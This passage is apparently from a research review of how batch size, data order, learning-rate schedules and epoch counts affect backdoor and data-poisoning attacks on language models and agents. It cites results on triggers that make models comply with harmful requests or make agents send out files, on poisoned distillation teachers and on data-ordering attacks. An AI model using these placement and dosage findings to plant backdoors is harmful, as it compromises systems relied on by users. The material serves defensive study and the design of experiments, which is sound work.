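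Reducing the honest clients' batch size from 128 to 32 lowered the highest attack success rate (ASR) that attackers could reach by adjusting their own batch size. The drop was 4, 24 and 67 percentage points for three attacks. Accuracy on clean images changed by less than one point. A fourth attack behaved differently because it scales up the malicious clients' updates and sometimes wrecked the whole model.

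Lachnit and Karame attribute this to the number of steps each client takes before the server averages the results:

steps per round = local epochs × (local examples / batch size)

With two epochs on 500 images, an honest client takes about 6 steps on full batches at a batch size of 128 and 30 at 32. With the smaller batch size, its copy of the model therefore moves further from the shared starting point and has more influence on the average. Malicious clients can gain influence in the same way, but only up to a limit. In ordinary training, clean and poisoned examples go through the same steps, so neither group can gain influence over the other this way. The result still supports the view that batch size matters largely through the number of steps. However, when Lachnit and Karame pooled all their runs in a regression, the link between the honest clients' batch size and the ASR during the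 attack fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07).

In vertical federated learning, the participants hold different information about the same examples, such as different columns of a table. Liu, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Trigger Essential?*, attacked such a system on four image datasets. The ASR fluctuated with no clear trend as batch size increased, while accuracy on the main task tended to fall. Although it is called a backdoor attack, this attack uses neither a trigger nor poisoned training data. A malicious participant trains normally, then sends false intermediate results once the model is in use. The result is therefore not evidence about whether batch size affects how a model learns a trigger.

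### Packing poison into fewer batches

Souly and colleagues varied how densely they packed poisoned examples into batches, which separates the number of poisoned examples from the number of poisoned updates. They resumed Pythia's pretraining from its halfway point and trained for 100 steps. Poisoned examples made up 10%, 25% or 50% of each poisoned batch, and a poisoned batch came at every step, every second step or every fifth. With 1,024 examples per batch, the total numbers of poisoned examples were roughly:

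| Share of a poisoned batch | Every step (100 poisoned updates) | Every 2 steps (50) | Every 5 steps (20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,200 | 5,100 | 2,000 |
| 25% | 25,600 | 12,800 | 5,100 |
| 50% | 51,200 | 25,600 | 10,200 |

When the share of poisoned examples in each poisoned batch was fixed, the attack success rate (ASR) depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. It made little difference whether poisoned batches came at every step or every fifth step. When more of the batch was poisoned, the model needed slightly fewer steps to reach the same ASR but had to see more poisoned examples. Batches that were 50% poisoned contained five times as many poisoned examples as batches that were 10% poisoned, so most of the extra examples did little to speed up the attack.

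Souly and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of successive gradient steps on poisoned data. Clean batches can come between these steps, since putting four between poisoned batches did little to weaken the attack. The model probably needs separate steps because every gradient in a batch is computed from the same weights. The 500th German continuation in a batch therefore pushes the weights in much the same direction as the first 499, and Adam's rescaling cancels part of the increase in gradient size. After a step, the weights are different, so another poisoned example can correct what the model still gets wrong.

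Packing was even less efficient when Souly and colleagues, in a separate experiment, trained Pythia on batches that contained only poison. The model reached a high ASR after only four updates, but those used about 4,100 poisoned examples. GPT-3.5-turbo learned the same switch to German from 50 to 90 examples at a batch size of 1. The models and learning rates differ, so packing is probably not the only reason for this gap.

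The number of poisoned updates isn't enough to predict success either. It was almost constant across the batch sizes Wang and colleagues tested, yet the attack success rate (ASR) fell from above 80% to below 5%, so how far each update moves the weights must matter too. Souly and colleagues' batches had at least 100 poisoned examples each, so every poisoned update strongly influenced the model. They expect real attacks to have too few poisoned examples per batch for packing to make a difference. In a controlled experiment, though, heavily poisoned batches will lead to an overestimate of the number of examples an attacker needs.

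### Poison first, last or spread out

Souly and colleagues also varied where poisoned examples appeared in the fine-tuning data. They trained Llama at a constant learning rate on 1,000 or 10,000 examples, with the poisoned ones at random positions, all at the beginning or all at the end. The block at the beginning or end also included the matching refusals of requests without the trigger.

Poison scattered through the training data worked best overall. Poison placed at the end was similarly effective with around 100 examples but failed with 20. Late poison works much less well when the learning rate falls towards zero during the run.

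The results for early poison are less clear because the paper describes them in two ways. According to the figure captions, poison at the beginning is mostly ineffective with both 1,000 and 10,000 examples. According to the text, 20 poisoned examples were enough at the beginning but not at the end. Both descriptions could be right if early poison leaves a weak backdoor that the later clean examples only partly erase. With 20 poisoned examples, a weak backdoor would be better than none, but it would be much weaker than what late poison achieves with 100. Late poison needs more than 20 examples in both accounts, so that result is safer to rely on.

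Souly and colleagues find it surprising that 20 late poisoned examples failed. They suggest that fine-tuning on clean data first moves the model to a state from which the backdoor is harder to learn. In support of this, the attack needed fewer poisoned examples when they followed about 1,000 clean ones than when they followed about 10,000.

But grouping also changes the number of poisoned updates. Twenty poisoned examples and 20 matching refusals fill just over one batch of 32, so the model gets only two or three poisoned updates. When the 20 poisoned examples are scattered among 10,000, the model gets about 19 poisoned updates. A block with 100 poisoned examples gives about seven. This difference in updates could explain why scattered poison works with fewer examples, and it fits the Pythia results. It can't explain a difference between poison at the beginning and poison at the end, where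 the number of updates is the same, or the effect of the amount of earlier clean data. Repeating the test at a batch size of 1 would separate the two explanations, since 20 poisoned examples would then give 20 updates wherever they were.

In pretraining, earlier clean data seemed to make no difference. Pythia learned the German switch from about four fully poisoned batches whether it started from the earliest checkpoint or the latest. But each of those batches contained 1,024 poisoned examples, so the test was too coarse to detect a shift like the one Souly and colleagues saw between 20 and 100 examples in Llama.

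The order of clean data used after poisoning may matter less. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) found no significant change in attack success rate when the order of the later clean fine-tuning stages was reversed. This result covers only one backdoor, which was optimised to survive such training.

### Order as an attack

An attacker can plant a backdoor by controlling the order of the data, even when every example is clean. In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (2021), the attacker changed no images or labels and only chose which images went into each batch. Some combinations of clean images have an average gradient close to that of an image with a trigger, so training on them has a similar effect. The experiment used 80 such batches, but three to five were enough for most models. The backdoor gave the attacker control mainly over inputs unlike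 the training data, which the model would probably have misclassified anyway.

This attack requires control over the batches, which someone who only adds documents to a public source doesn't have. It could matter to a trainer who uses someone else's data-loading software or receives data already divided into batches. Reshuffling the examples with trusted code would break up the chosen combinations, but it wouldn't protect against ordinary poisoned examples, which worked best in random order in Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning runs.

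## Learning rate and its schedule

At a lower learning rate, each poisoned example moves the weights less, so installing a backdoor takes more of them. But in the one experiment that measured both, the number of examples needed rose by a smaller factor than the learning rate fell.

### From 20 to 90 poisoned examples

Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 examples at several constant learning rates, with five runs per setting. The backdoor, which was meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, reached a high attack success rate over a range of learning rates, but lower learning rates required more poisoned examples.

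Souly and colleagues varied the learning rate when fine-tuning GPT-3.5-turbo with a backdoor that makes it switch to German. OpenAI's fine-tuning service lets customers set a learning-rate multiplier, but not the learning rate itself. They trained on 1,000 examples for one epoch at a batch size of 1, with multipliers from 1 to 16 and between 0 and 180 poisoned examples, in steps of 10. The attack success rate passed 80% with 20 poisoned examples at a multiplier of 16, and with 90 at a multiplier of 1.

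### Rate times exposures

The toy model of the German backdoor suggests a simple rule. Early in training, *k* exposures raise the trigger weight by about *k* × η / B. If the backdoor forms once this weight passes a fixed level, then at a given batch size

learning rate × exposures needed = constant

In the GPT-3.5-turbo runs, a learning rate 16 times lower required only 4.5 times as many exposures. If the required exposures were inversely proportional to the learning rate, it would have required 16 times as many, so that rule doesn't hold for these runs.

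The steps of 10 make both thresholds imprecise, but the rule's ratio of 16 is still too high. The threshold was between 10 and 20 examples at the highest multiplier and between 80 and 90 at the lowest, so the ratio is between 4 and 9. If it were 16, the threshold at the highest multiplier would be below six examples, and the run with 10 should have succeeded, but it failed. Chance differences between runs could widen the range somewhat.

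A curve through the two endpoints gives

exposures needed ∝ learning rate^(−0.54)

which is close to an inverse square root. Souly and colleagues used a multiplier of 2 in their main GPT-3.5-turbo runs, which allows a rough check:

| Multiplier | Fixed budget, starting from 90 | Curve through both endpoints | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| 2 | 45 | 62 | 50 to 90, over three dataset sizes |
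| 16 | 6 | 20 | 20 |

The curve fits better at a multiplier of 2, but the budget falls outside the measured range by only five examples. The requirement could be nearly proportional at low learning rates and level off at high ones.

It may level off for at least two reasons. First, unlike in the toy model, clean examples also change the weights behind a real trigger. A higher rate enlarges those changes too, so the model may forget more between poisoned examples. Second, the model has to learn to answer any question in German after the phrase, and six questions may be too few to learn this from at any learning rate. Each example appeared only once, so this experiment can't separate the effect of the number of exposures from that of the number of distinct examples. Training on ten poisoned examples for several epochs at each rate would help separate the two.

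The actual learning rates are also unknown, because OpenAI's reference page, *Create fine-tuning job*, describes the multiplier as a scaling factor for the learning rate and gives no base rate. If the service caps the rate, for instance, a multiplier of 16 wouldn't mean a rate 16 times higher. Few people can now repeat the experiment, because OpenAI closed fine-tuning in May 2026 to organisations that had never used it, and in July to those that hadn't recently run a fine-tuned model. An open model such as Llama would be a better choice, since the experimenter would know the actual rates.

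### Warm-up and decay

Trainers rarely keep the learning rate constant. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) describes a common schedule with three phases. The rate rises linearly from zero to a peak (the warm-up), stays there for a while, and then falls linearly to zero (the decay). Many schedules leave out the middle phase. With *w* warm-up steps and T steps in total, the rate at a later step *t* is then

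η(*t*) = peak rate × (1 − (*t* − *w*) / (T − *w*))

A cosine schedule also falls from the peak, but slowly at first, faster in the middle and slowly again at the end.

Under a schedule, the effect of a poisoned example depends on when the model sees it. Take a one-epoch run with linear decay to zero and no warm-up. As in Souly and colleagues' ordering experiments, 100 poisoned examples and 100 matching refusals are either scattered or grouped in one block. The poisoned examples then get the following average learning rate, as a share of the peak:

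| Position of the poison | 10,000 examples in total | 1,000 examples in total |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered | 50% | 50% |
| Block at the beginning | 99% | 90% |
| Block at the end | 1% | 10% |

Souly and colleagues ran this comparison on Llama with a learning rate that fell linearly from 5 × 10⁻⁵. Scattered poison worked about as well as at a constant rate, although the average rate was much lower. Late poison was ineffective with both 1,000 and 10,000 examples, whereas a late block of about 100 poisoned examples had worked well at a constant 5 × 10⁻⁵. They attribute the failure to the small learning rate at the end of training, which is convincing because the data order was the same in both experiments.

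Poison placed early in training was mostly ineffective too, even though the model saw it at the highest learning rate. The sum of the learning rates at which the model saw the poison therefore doesn't predict success either; the clean training that follows also matters.

An example's position in the dataset matters less when training lasts several epochs. In a four-epoch run with linear decay and no reshuffling, the last example in the dataset is trained at 75%, 50%, 25% and 0% of the peak learning rate, an average of 37.5%. The first example averages 62.5%. Poison late in the dataset is therefore at a disadvantage mainly in pretraining and one-epoch fine-tuning.

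### How much of each update remains

Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, give a formula for how much each AdamW update contributes to the final weights. AdamW has a setting called weight decay, λ, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. The contribution of update *i* is proportional to

*c*ᵢ = ηᵢ × λ × (1 − ηᵢ₊₁ × λ) × … × (1 − η_T × λ)

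where ηᵢ is the learning rate at step *i*. A late update contributes little if ηᵢ is near zero. An early one contributes little if many later steps have shrunk it.

In short fine-tuning runs, weight decay shrinks early updates very little. Llama's run on 10,000 examples took 313 steps. At a constant learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and a weight decay of 0.1 (a value chosen for illustration), all 313 steps would shrink an early update by less than 0.2%. Each update's contribution is then almost exactly proportional to the learning rate, which explains why late poison failed but not why early poison did.

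Bergsma and colleagues describe a second effect on early data, which is that the rest of the model keeps changing after an update, so an update that reduced the loss on an early batch may no longer do so. They predict how well the final model fits each batch by multiplying a power of *c*ᵢ by a power of the fraction of training completed at that batch. The and second factor favours later batches. When the learning rate decays to zero, the two effects together mean that the final model best fits batches from shortly before the end of training.

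They tested this with clean data. For each schedule, they pretrained ten models of 610 million weights, inserting a block of code-rich text into a different tenth of each run. With a schedule that dropped to 1% of the peak rate after 70% of the steps, the best place for this text was before the drop. With linear decay to zero, the model fitted data from near the end of training well, but the fit worsened as the rate approached zero. By analogy, a poisoned source that arrives late in pretraining could still have considerable influence, unless it arrives in the very last steps.

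At a constant learning rate, the most recent training data has the most influence on the model. *Straight to Zero* (2025) reports that models trained at a constant rate strongly overfitted to the end of their training data, while those trained with linear decay to zero did not. This fits the Llama results, where poison added late in training worked at a constant rate but failed under decay.

The same reversal appears in *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026), which studied when to introduce a fixed amount of mathematical text during continued pretraining. When the learning rate decayed throughout, a model with 630 million weights learned more from this text if it came earlier, mixed with ordinary web text. When the rate was constant, the model learned most if all the mathematical text came at the end. The best results came from keeping the rate high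 after the mathematical text was introduced and decaying it only over the last 10% to 40% of the remaining steps.

None of these pretraining experiments included poison, and they measured loss, which can miss a backdoor. But the optimizer treats poisoned and clean examples alike, so a schedule that helps the model learn more from late data probably also makes any poison in that data more effective. This matters because developers often save specialised data for the final stage of pretraining.

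### Pythia at its original rates

When Souly and colleagues poisoned the three Pythia checkpoints at their original learning rates, the German switch reached a high attack success rate after roughly the same number of fully poisoned batches as at the shared low rate. The results were noisier at the earliest checkpoint, where the learning rate was highest.

If the budget were fixed, the earliest checkpoint should have needed fewer batches. It did not, but this is only weak evidence against a fixed budget, because such large batches would hide a change of a few hundred examples. Because of the noise, experimenters probably need more seeds at higher learning rates.

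### Learning-rate sweeps on Qwen3-8B agents

Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed data on high and low learning rates in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B as an agent that uses tools such as email, files and a calendar. The triggers included the user's location, internet address and language, and the target output was an unauthorised action. They tested a range of learning rates for seven combinations of trigger and action before studying how to remove the backdoors.

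Half of the examples in these runs were poisoned. Most of the runs that Huang and colleagues list took 3,920 steps at a batch size of 2, which amounts to about 980 poisoned examples and 3,920 exposures to them over four epochs.

However, a very low learning rate prevented the backdoor. With full fine-tuning, which trains all the weights, the attack success rate (ASR) was zero for all seven combinations at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and close to its maximum by about 10⁻⁵. With LoRA, two of the seven combinations still had an ASR of zero at 3 × 10⁻⁶.

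High rates caused the opposite problem. For three combinations trained with LoRA, the table gives the ASR, followed by the share of 26 ordinary tasks that the agent completed:

| Trigger and action | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴ | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻³ | 3 × 10⁻³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request in French, adds a calendar event | 100%, 65% | 100%, 4% | 100%, 0% | 100%, 8% | 69%, 0% |
| Range of internet addresses, sends out a file | 35%, 77% | 100%, 27% | 100%, 4% | 50%, 8% | 32%, 4% |
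| One city, sends out a file | 100%, 81% | 100%, 73% | 100%, 0% | 100%, 8% | 88%, 12% |

The original Qwen3-8B completed 50% to 69% of ordinary tasks, depending on the task set, so an agent that completes 65% is performing normally and one that completes 4% is broken. At the highest learning rates, the backdoor also began to fail. In another combination, both the attack success rate (ASR) and the share of completed tasks fell to zero at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻³.

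The best LoRA rate ranged from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴, depending on the combination. The last two rows of the table have the same action, but at 3 × 10⁻⁵ the model responded to the city every time and to the address range only 35% of the time, probably because a range of addresses is harder to recognise than one name. At 10⁻³, the agent with the address trigger largely stopped distinguishing inputs with the trigger from those without it, and sent out the file on 43% of inputs without the trigger.

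The clean data probably caused a large part of the damage to ordinary performance. All three combinations in the table use a set of everyday tasks. Huang and colleagues also list eight LoRA runs at 3 × 10⁻⁴ on banking and office tasks, and these agents completed 55% to 88% of their ordinary tasks with an ASR of at least 88%. When they fine-tuned a model on clean everyday tasks alone, it completed none of the 26, because it never closed its reasoning section, so the program couldn't find its tool calls. They blame a lack of variety in that training data. The backdoor runs used a more varied mixture but may have had a milder version of the same problem.

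Full fine-tuning produced a stranger result. For two combinations, the share of completed tasks collapsed at 3 × 10⁻⁵, the study's default rate, and was much higher on either side:

| Trigger and action | 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request in French, adds a calendar event | 77% | 4% | 38% |
| Range of internet addresses, sends out a file | 62% | 0% | 62% |

The collapse did not show up in the ASR or the false trigger rate. Each result comes from one seed, so Huang and colleagues can't rule out unstable training. Someone who tested only 3 × 10⁻⁵ might conclude that these backdoors ruin the agent, even though they are well hidden at 10⁻⁵. Huang and colleagues' rule is to choose the lowest learning rate with a high ASR and few false triggers. This rule selected 10⁻⁵ over the default in four of the seven combinations.

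### Choosing a rate for unvetted data

Lowering the learning rate gives only modest protection. If the GPT-3.5-turbo curve applied elsewhere, a rate four times lower would roughly double the number of poisoned examples needed. An attacker might easily supply that many, and the lower rate could make the model noticeably worse. A rate low enough to block a backdoor may also be too low for the model to learn its intended task. A lower rate can still be one part of a defence.

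It makes more sense to choose the learning rate for ordinary performance and then test for backdoors at that rate. A pilot run on suspect data should use the same peak rate and schedule as the real run and introduce the data at the same stage. A pilot can miss a backdoor that the real run will learn if it uses a lower rate, or if it puts the suspect data at the end of the decay while the real run mixes it throughout training.

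A trainer could train on data from an untrusted source last, when a decaying schedule has made the learning rate low. Souly and colleagues' results suggest that this would weaken the poison, but they didn't test it as a defence. The model would also learn less from the good examples in that source, so the trainer might lose little more by leaving the source out.

### Reviewing a study that tested one rate

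Many poisoning studies use a single learning rate, including Wang and colleagues' study of code models. *Backdoors in Code Summarizers* (2025), another version of their paper, says that the learning rate might matter but that they lacked the resources to test it. They found that nine or fewer poisoned examples were usually enough at the one rate they used. A lower rate would probably require more.

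A learning rate that suits one method may not suit another, so comparisons between methods need more care. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) re-evaluated ten LoRA methods, tuning the learning rate for each. It concluded that ordinary LoRA often matched or beat the newer variants, and that badly chosen rates had given a false impression of progress. An optimizer or adapter could likewise appear to resist backdoors only because the learning rate was too low. The fairest test is to tune each method's learning rate on clean data, then train them all with the same poison added.

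A reviewer could reasonably ask for three or more learning rates, each about three times the last, with several seeds at each. They should range from one at which the model barely learns the ordinary task to one at which its performance on that task begins to fall. The paper needs to report ASR, clean accuracy and false trigger rate at every learning rate, since the Qwen3-8B agents could have a perfect ASR and no false triggers while failing nearly every ordinary task. If only one learning rate is feasible, the paper should show that it trains the model well on clean data and limit any claim about the number of poisoned examples to that rate and schedule.

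## Number of epochs, and stopping early as a protection

Doubling the number of epochs doubles the model's exposure to poisoned examples, but also to clean ones. In most experiments the backdoor got stronger with more epochs, though in a few runs it later faded.

### Five poisoned examples over ten epochs

Wang and colleagues measured the ASR of their code-summarising models over ten epochs. They stopped at ten because the summaries hardly improved after that and sometimes got worse. The results at a batch size of 1 were:

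| Poisoned examples in 10,000 | Epochs | Exposures | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 to 3 | 5 to 15 | below 0.01% on average for CodeT5 and PLBART |
| 5 | 4 | 20 | above 90% for CodeT5+ with the identical trigger |
| 5 | 10 | 50 | about 25% for CodeT5+ with the identical trigger |
| 10 | 4 | 40 | close to its final level in most cases |
| 500 | 1 | 500 | above 99% |

The models needed several epochs to learn the trigger when there were few poisoned examples, but only one when 5% of the data was poisoned. The false trigger rate showed no clear trend over the epochs, so tests on clean inputs would not have revealed that the models were learning the trigger.

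The fall from 90% to 25% in CodeT5+ was steady, and CodeT5 with the rule-based trigger also declined between epochs 7 and 10. Wang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. With only five poisoned examples, a model can memorise each piece of code as a whole, and it then fails to recognise the trigger in unfamiliar code. A simple check would be to test the model on the five poisoned training examples at every epoch. If it memorised them, it should still produce the target sentence for these five while failing on new code, whereas if it was forgetting the trigger, it should begin to fail on both.

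Training for longer is not a defence, even if Wang and colleagues are right about why the ASR declines. A backdoor with an ASR of 25% still works, and with ten poisoned examples the ASR mostly levelled off instead of falling. The decline matters more to experimenters, because someone who tested only the final model would report an ASR of 25% for a run in which it had earlier passed 90%.

### A backdoor that appeared after epoch 8

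In ordinary distillation, a student model learns to imitate responses that a teacher model has written. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the responses itself and the teacher gives feedback on each token. For a token *v*, the feedback is

*r*(*v*) = log(teacher's probability of *v*) − log(student's probability of *v*)

which is positive if the teacher finds the token more likely than the student does. Training raises the probability of tokens with positive feedback and lowers that of tokens with negative feedback.

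Developers have begun to use on-policy distillation to teach models to refuse harmful requests. *Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?* (Luo, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens if the teacher has a backdoor. The teachers refused nearly all harmful requests but complied with most when a trigger was present. The training data consisted of 1,000 prompts without the trigger and 10 to 100 with it. A poisoned example is only a prompt, since the student writes the response.

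With ten poisoned prompts, and a teacher and student of 3 billion weights each, the share of harmful requests that the student answered changed as follows:

| Test requests | Before training | Epoch 4 | Epoch 8 | Epoch 12 | Epoch 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the trigger | 32.5% | 2.5% | 2.4% | 44.7% | about 67% |
| Without the trigger | 33.0% | 1.9% | 2.3% | 3.1% | still low |

The student first learned to refuse all harmful requests, even those with the trigger, and only later learned to make an exception for the trigger. Someone who tested it at epoch 8 would have concluded that ten poisoned prompts were harmless and that the training had made the model much safer.

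Other pairs of models took longer. When the teacher and student both had 7 billion weights, ten poisoned prompts gave an ASR of 27% at epoch 16, and most of the rise came in the last two epochs. When the teacher was larger than the student, ten prompts had no visible effect in 16 epochs. But with 30 prompts, the ASR for a student with 1.5 billion weights rose from 0.8% at epoch 8 to 81% at epoch 16, so a longer run might have produced a backdoor with ten prompts too.

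Luo and colleagues attribute the delay to how the feedback works. In their main runs, the teacher gave feedback only on the student's 16 most likely tokens at each point. A student that has just learned to refuse gives the opening words of a harmful answer a very low probability, so they are not among the 16. Their scores then rise only indirectly, as refusals become less likely, and in proportion to the small probability they already have. After enough passes, these words enter the top 16 and the teacher's feedback acts on them directly.

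As evidence, Luo and colleagues measured how often the student's most likely token matched the teacher's on prompts with the trigger. The match rate rose slowly up to epoch 8 and quickly afterwards. This nearly measures the backdoor itself, so it does little to confirm the cause, but it shows that the student was already starting to learn the backdoor while its ASR was near zero.

In ordinary fine-tuning, the poisoned examples contain the target output, so the model doesn't have to find it first. That may be why Wang and colleagues' models needed only about four epochs.

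### Ten repeats and ten distinct examples

In the toy model of the German backdoor, one example seen ten times raises the trigger weight as much as ten examples seen once each. But a real poisoned example also has its own features, such as its particular question, and the model can use those to predict the target output.

Suppose that each of *k* poisoned examples has *c* features that no other example shares, each as strong as the trigger. The trigger weight rises at every exposure, while an example's own weights rise only when that example comes up. If each of those own weights has risen by *u*, the trigger weight has risen by about *k* × *u*. The share of the learned association that depends on the trigger is then

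*k* × *u* / (*k* × *u* + *c* × *u*) = *k* / (*k* + *c*)

If *c* is 10, a value chosen for illustration, the share is 9% for one poisoned example, 50% for ten and 91% for a hundred. The share doesn't depend on the number of epochs. On this account, repeating the poisoned examples makes the model fit them better, but the number of distinct examples determines how much of that fit carries over to new inputs.

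The experiments give mixed evidence. A single poisoned example never worked for Wang and colleagues, even after ten epochs. This fits the formula, but ten exposures may be too few, since five distinct examples had not worked in CodeT5 or PLBART after 15 exposures either. A comparison at 50 exposures gives stronger evidence. Five examples over ten epochs left CodeT5+ with an ASR of about 25%, whereas with ten examples over five epochs, the ASR had in most cases reached its final level, usually above 80%. But the run with five examples also had twice as much clean training, which could have weakened the trigger.

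In Luo and colleagues' results, repeating prompts seems to work better than adding new ones. When the student and teacher each had 3 billion weights, ten prompts over 12 epochs gave an ASR of 44.7%, and 30 prompts over four epochs gave 2.2%. Both runs had 120 exposures, but the first had about three times as much training, which gave the student more time to move towards the teacher. Its repeats were also not exact, because the student writes a new response to the same prompt each time. In the student with 1.5 billion weights, repeating prompts and adding new ones were about equally effective. Training on 30 prompts over 12 epochs (360 exposures) gave 18.8%, and 50 prompts over eight epochs (400 exposures) gave 20.1%.

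Repeating poisoned examples within a dataset can also strengthen an attack. Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, taught a translation model to mistranslate a phrase, using poisoned examples that avoided the key words. The attack began to work with more than 50 examples, and repeating them to reach 150 raised the ASR to over 40%. The researchers did not compare this with a run on 150 distinct examples.

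The clearest evidence that variety among poisoned examples matters comes from Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*. They fine-tuned models on 756 tasks and tried to make them fail at any task when a trigger phrase was present. They always used 756 poisoned examples, but spread them over two to 72 tasks. With two poisoned tasks, the trigger lowered scores on new tasks by 10.6 points, hardly more than the 8.1 points in an unpoisoned model. With 36 poisoned tasks, it lowered them by 42.9 to 46.0 points. Examples of the same task are similar, so they act somewhat like repeats, but the experiment varied the kind of example, and its result may not hold for exact copies.

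Souly and colleagues trained for one epoch in their main fine-tuning runs, so the model saw each poisoned example only once. Their results therefore can't show whether the number of distinct poisoned examples or the total number of exposures to them matters.

An experimenter could test whether repeating a poisoned example has the same effect as adding a new one. One run would train for one epoch on 40 distinct poisoned examples, and the other would train for one epoch on ten poisoned examples copied four times each, with the same clean data. Both runs would have the same number of poisoned exposures, poison fraction and number of steps. Until someone runs this test on several models, it is safest for a trainer to count each repeat as a new poisoned example.

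### Stopping between the task and the trigger

If a model learns its main task before it learns the trigger, a trainer could stop training in between, as Wallace and colleagues suggested in 2020. When they fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa to classify film reviews, its accuracy on ordinary reviews rose quickly then levelled off, while the ASR climbed gradually. They described stopping early as a moderate defence that lowers accuracy somewhat.

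Zhu, Qin and colleagues developed the idea in 2022 in *Moderate-fitting as a Natural Backdoor Defender for Pre-trained Language Models*. They argue that a pretrained model goes through two stages when it trains on poisoned data. In the first, moderate fitting, it learns the patterns that most examples share. In the second, overfitting, it also learns rare patterns, including the trigger. They tried three methods of keeping RoBERTa in the first stage: training for fewer epochs, lowering the learning rate, and reducing the number of independent ways the weights could change.

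These methods were tested on film reviews, news topics and hate speech. Some triggers added meaningless words or a sentence, while others changed the grammar or style of the whole text.

In the third method, Zhu and colleagues trained only a small added module and forced all its changes through a narrow bottleneck. Narrowing the bottleneck from 32 dimensions to 4 cut the ASR of inserted words on film reviews from 97.2% to 8.1%, while accuracy fell only from 94.5% to 93.7%. The classifier misjudges about 6% of reviews anyway, so an ASR of 8.1% shows little sign of a backdoor. Ordinary adapters without the bottleneck did not protect the model well.

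Fewer epochs and lower learning rates cost more. These are the results for an inserted sentence:

| Learning rate | Epochs | Learning rate × epochs | ASR | Accuracy on clean reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 10 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 99.9% | 94.9% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 | 10⁻⁵ | 87.0% | 93.0% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 10 | 10⁻⁵ | 94.1% | 93.0% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 35.2% | 90.8% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 60.8% | 91.6% |

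Zhu and colleagues expected that fewer epochs and a lower learning rate would have roughly the same effect, and the table mostly supports this. Runs with the same product of learning rate and epochs had similar accuracy, although the ASR was lower with fewer epochs. Neither method offers a good tradeoff here, since cutting the ASR to a still substantial 35.2% raised the error rate on clean reviews from 5.1% to 9.2%.

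The defence was weaker against triggers that changed the whole text. When the trigger was a biblical style, training for one epoch instead of ten lowered the ASR only from 86.2% to 61.8%. With a grammatical trigger in the news data, neither fewer epochs nor a lower learning rate reduced the ASR much. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the model learns these triggers easily because they change the text so much. Part of the remaining ASR may not come from a backdoor, because Shen and colleagues found that rewriting a review in another style can change even an unpoisoned model's answer.

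### What early stopping costs in a larger model

Wan and colleagues tested early stopping on a model with 3 billion weights, fine-tuned on ten datasets about sentiment and offensive language, with roughly 500 examples from each dataset and 100 poisoned examples in all. The poison made the model classify any text containing a certain name as positive. They measured how often the model misclassified negative texts containing the name in 13 datasets it had not trained on.

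| Training | Negative texts misread as positive | Loss of ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ten epochs at 10⁻⁵ | 92.8% | none (baseline) |
| Stopped after two epochs | 21.4% | 4.5% |
| Ten epochs at 10⁻⁶ | 29.9% | 8.0% |

Stopping early was better than lowering the learning rate on both measures, at least for this model and trigger. The misreading rate changed most between epochs 3 and 6. Larger models needed fewer epochs to reach the same rate, so a stopping point that protects a small model may come too late for a larger one.

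Early stopping also weakens rare skills that the trainer wants. Zhu and colleagues showed this by mixing 464 news examples into 6,920 film reviews, with no poison. Training for one epoch instead of ten lowered accuracy from 95.0% to 93.7% on the reviews and from 92.8% to 83.9% on the news. Cutting the learning rate tenfold, from 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 5 × 10⁻⁷, lowered news accuracy from 93.1% to 69.1%. They offered this as evidence for the two stages. A trainer who looks only at average accuracy could miss most of this loss, which may also affect uncommon languages or specialised questions.

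### Early stopping against untargeted poison

Early stopping is easier to use against poison that lowers general accuracy, because the trainer can see the damage. Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective*, trained image classifiers for 100 epochs on CIFAR10 photographs. Every training image contained a faint pattern intended to stop the classifier from learning to recognise ordinary photographs. They compared the final accuracy on clean images with the highest accuracy at any point in the run:

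| Type of pattern | Highest accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Strong attack, computed separately for each image | 57.3% | 8.2% |
| Weaker version of the same attack | 83.4% | 61.8% |
| Pattern that makes each image easy to fit | 33.8% | 32.8% |
| Four coloured squares, the same for every image in a class | 24.5% | 11.5% |

The first pattern looks very damaging at the end of training, but stopping at epoch 8 would have given a classifier seven times as accurate. With the last two patterns, stopping at any epoch would have given a poor classifier. Accuracy generally peaked lower when the training loss fell quickly, because the network learned the pattern before it learned much about the photographs.

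A trainer who saves the model with the best validation accuracy gets this protection even without suspecting that the data is poisoned. But the validation images have to be clean, because images from the same source as the training set may contain the same patterns, and then accuracy will seem to keep improving. Even with clean validation data, 57.3% is poor for a network that reached 87.1% on the least harmful pattern.

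Validation accuracy normally stays high when a model is backdoored, so it doesn't help a trainer decide when to stop. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that there is no good criterion for stopping, because a trainer who doesn't know the trigger can't measure the ASR.

### Tests since 2022

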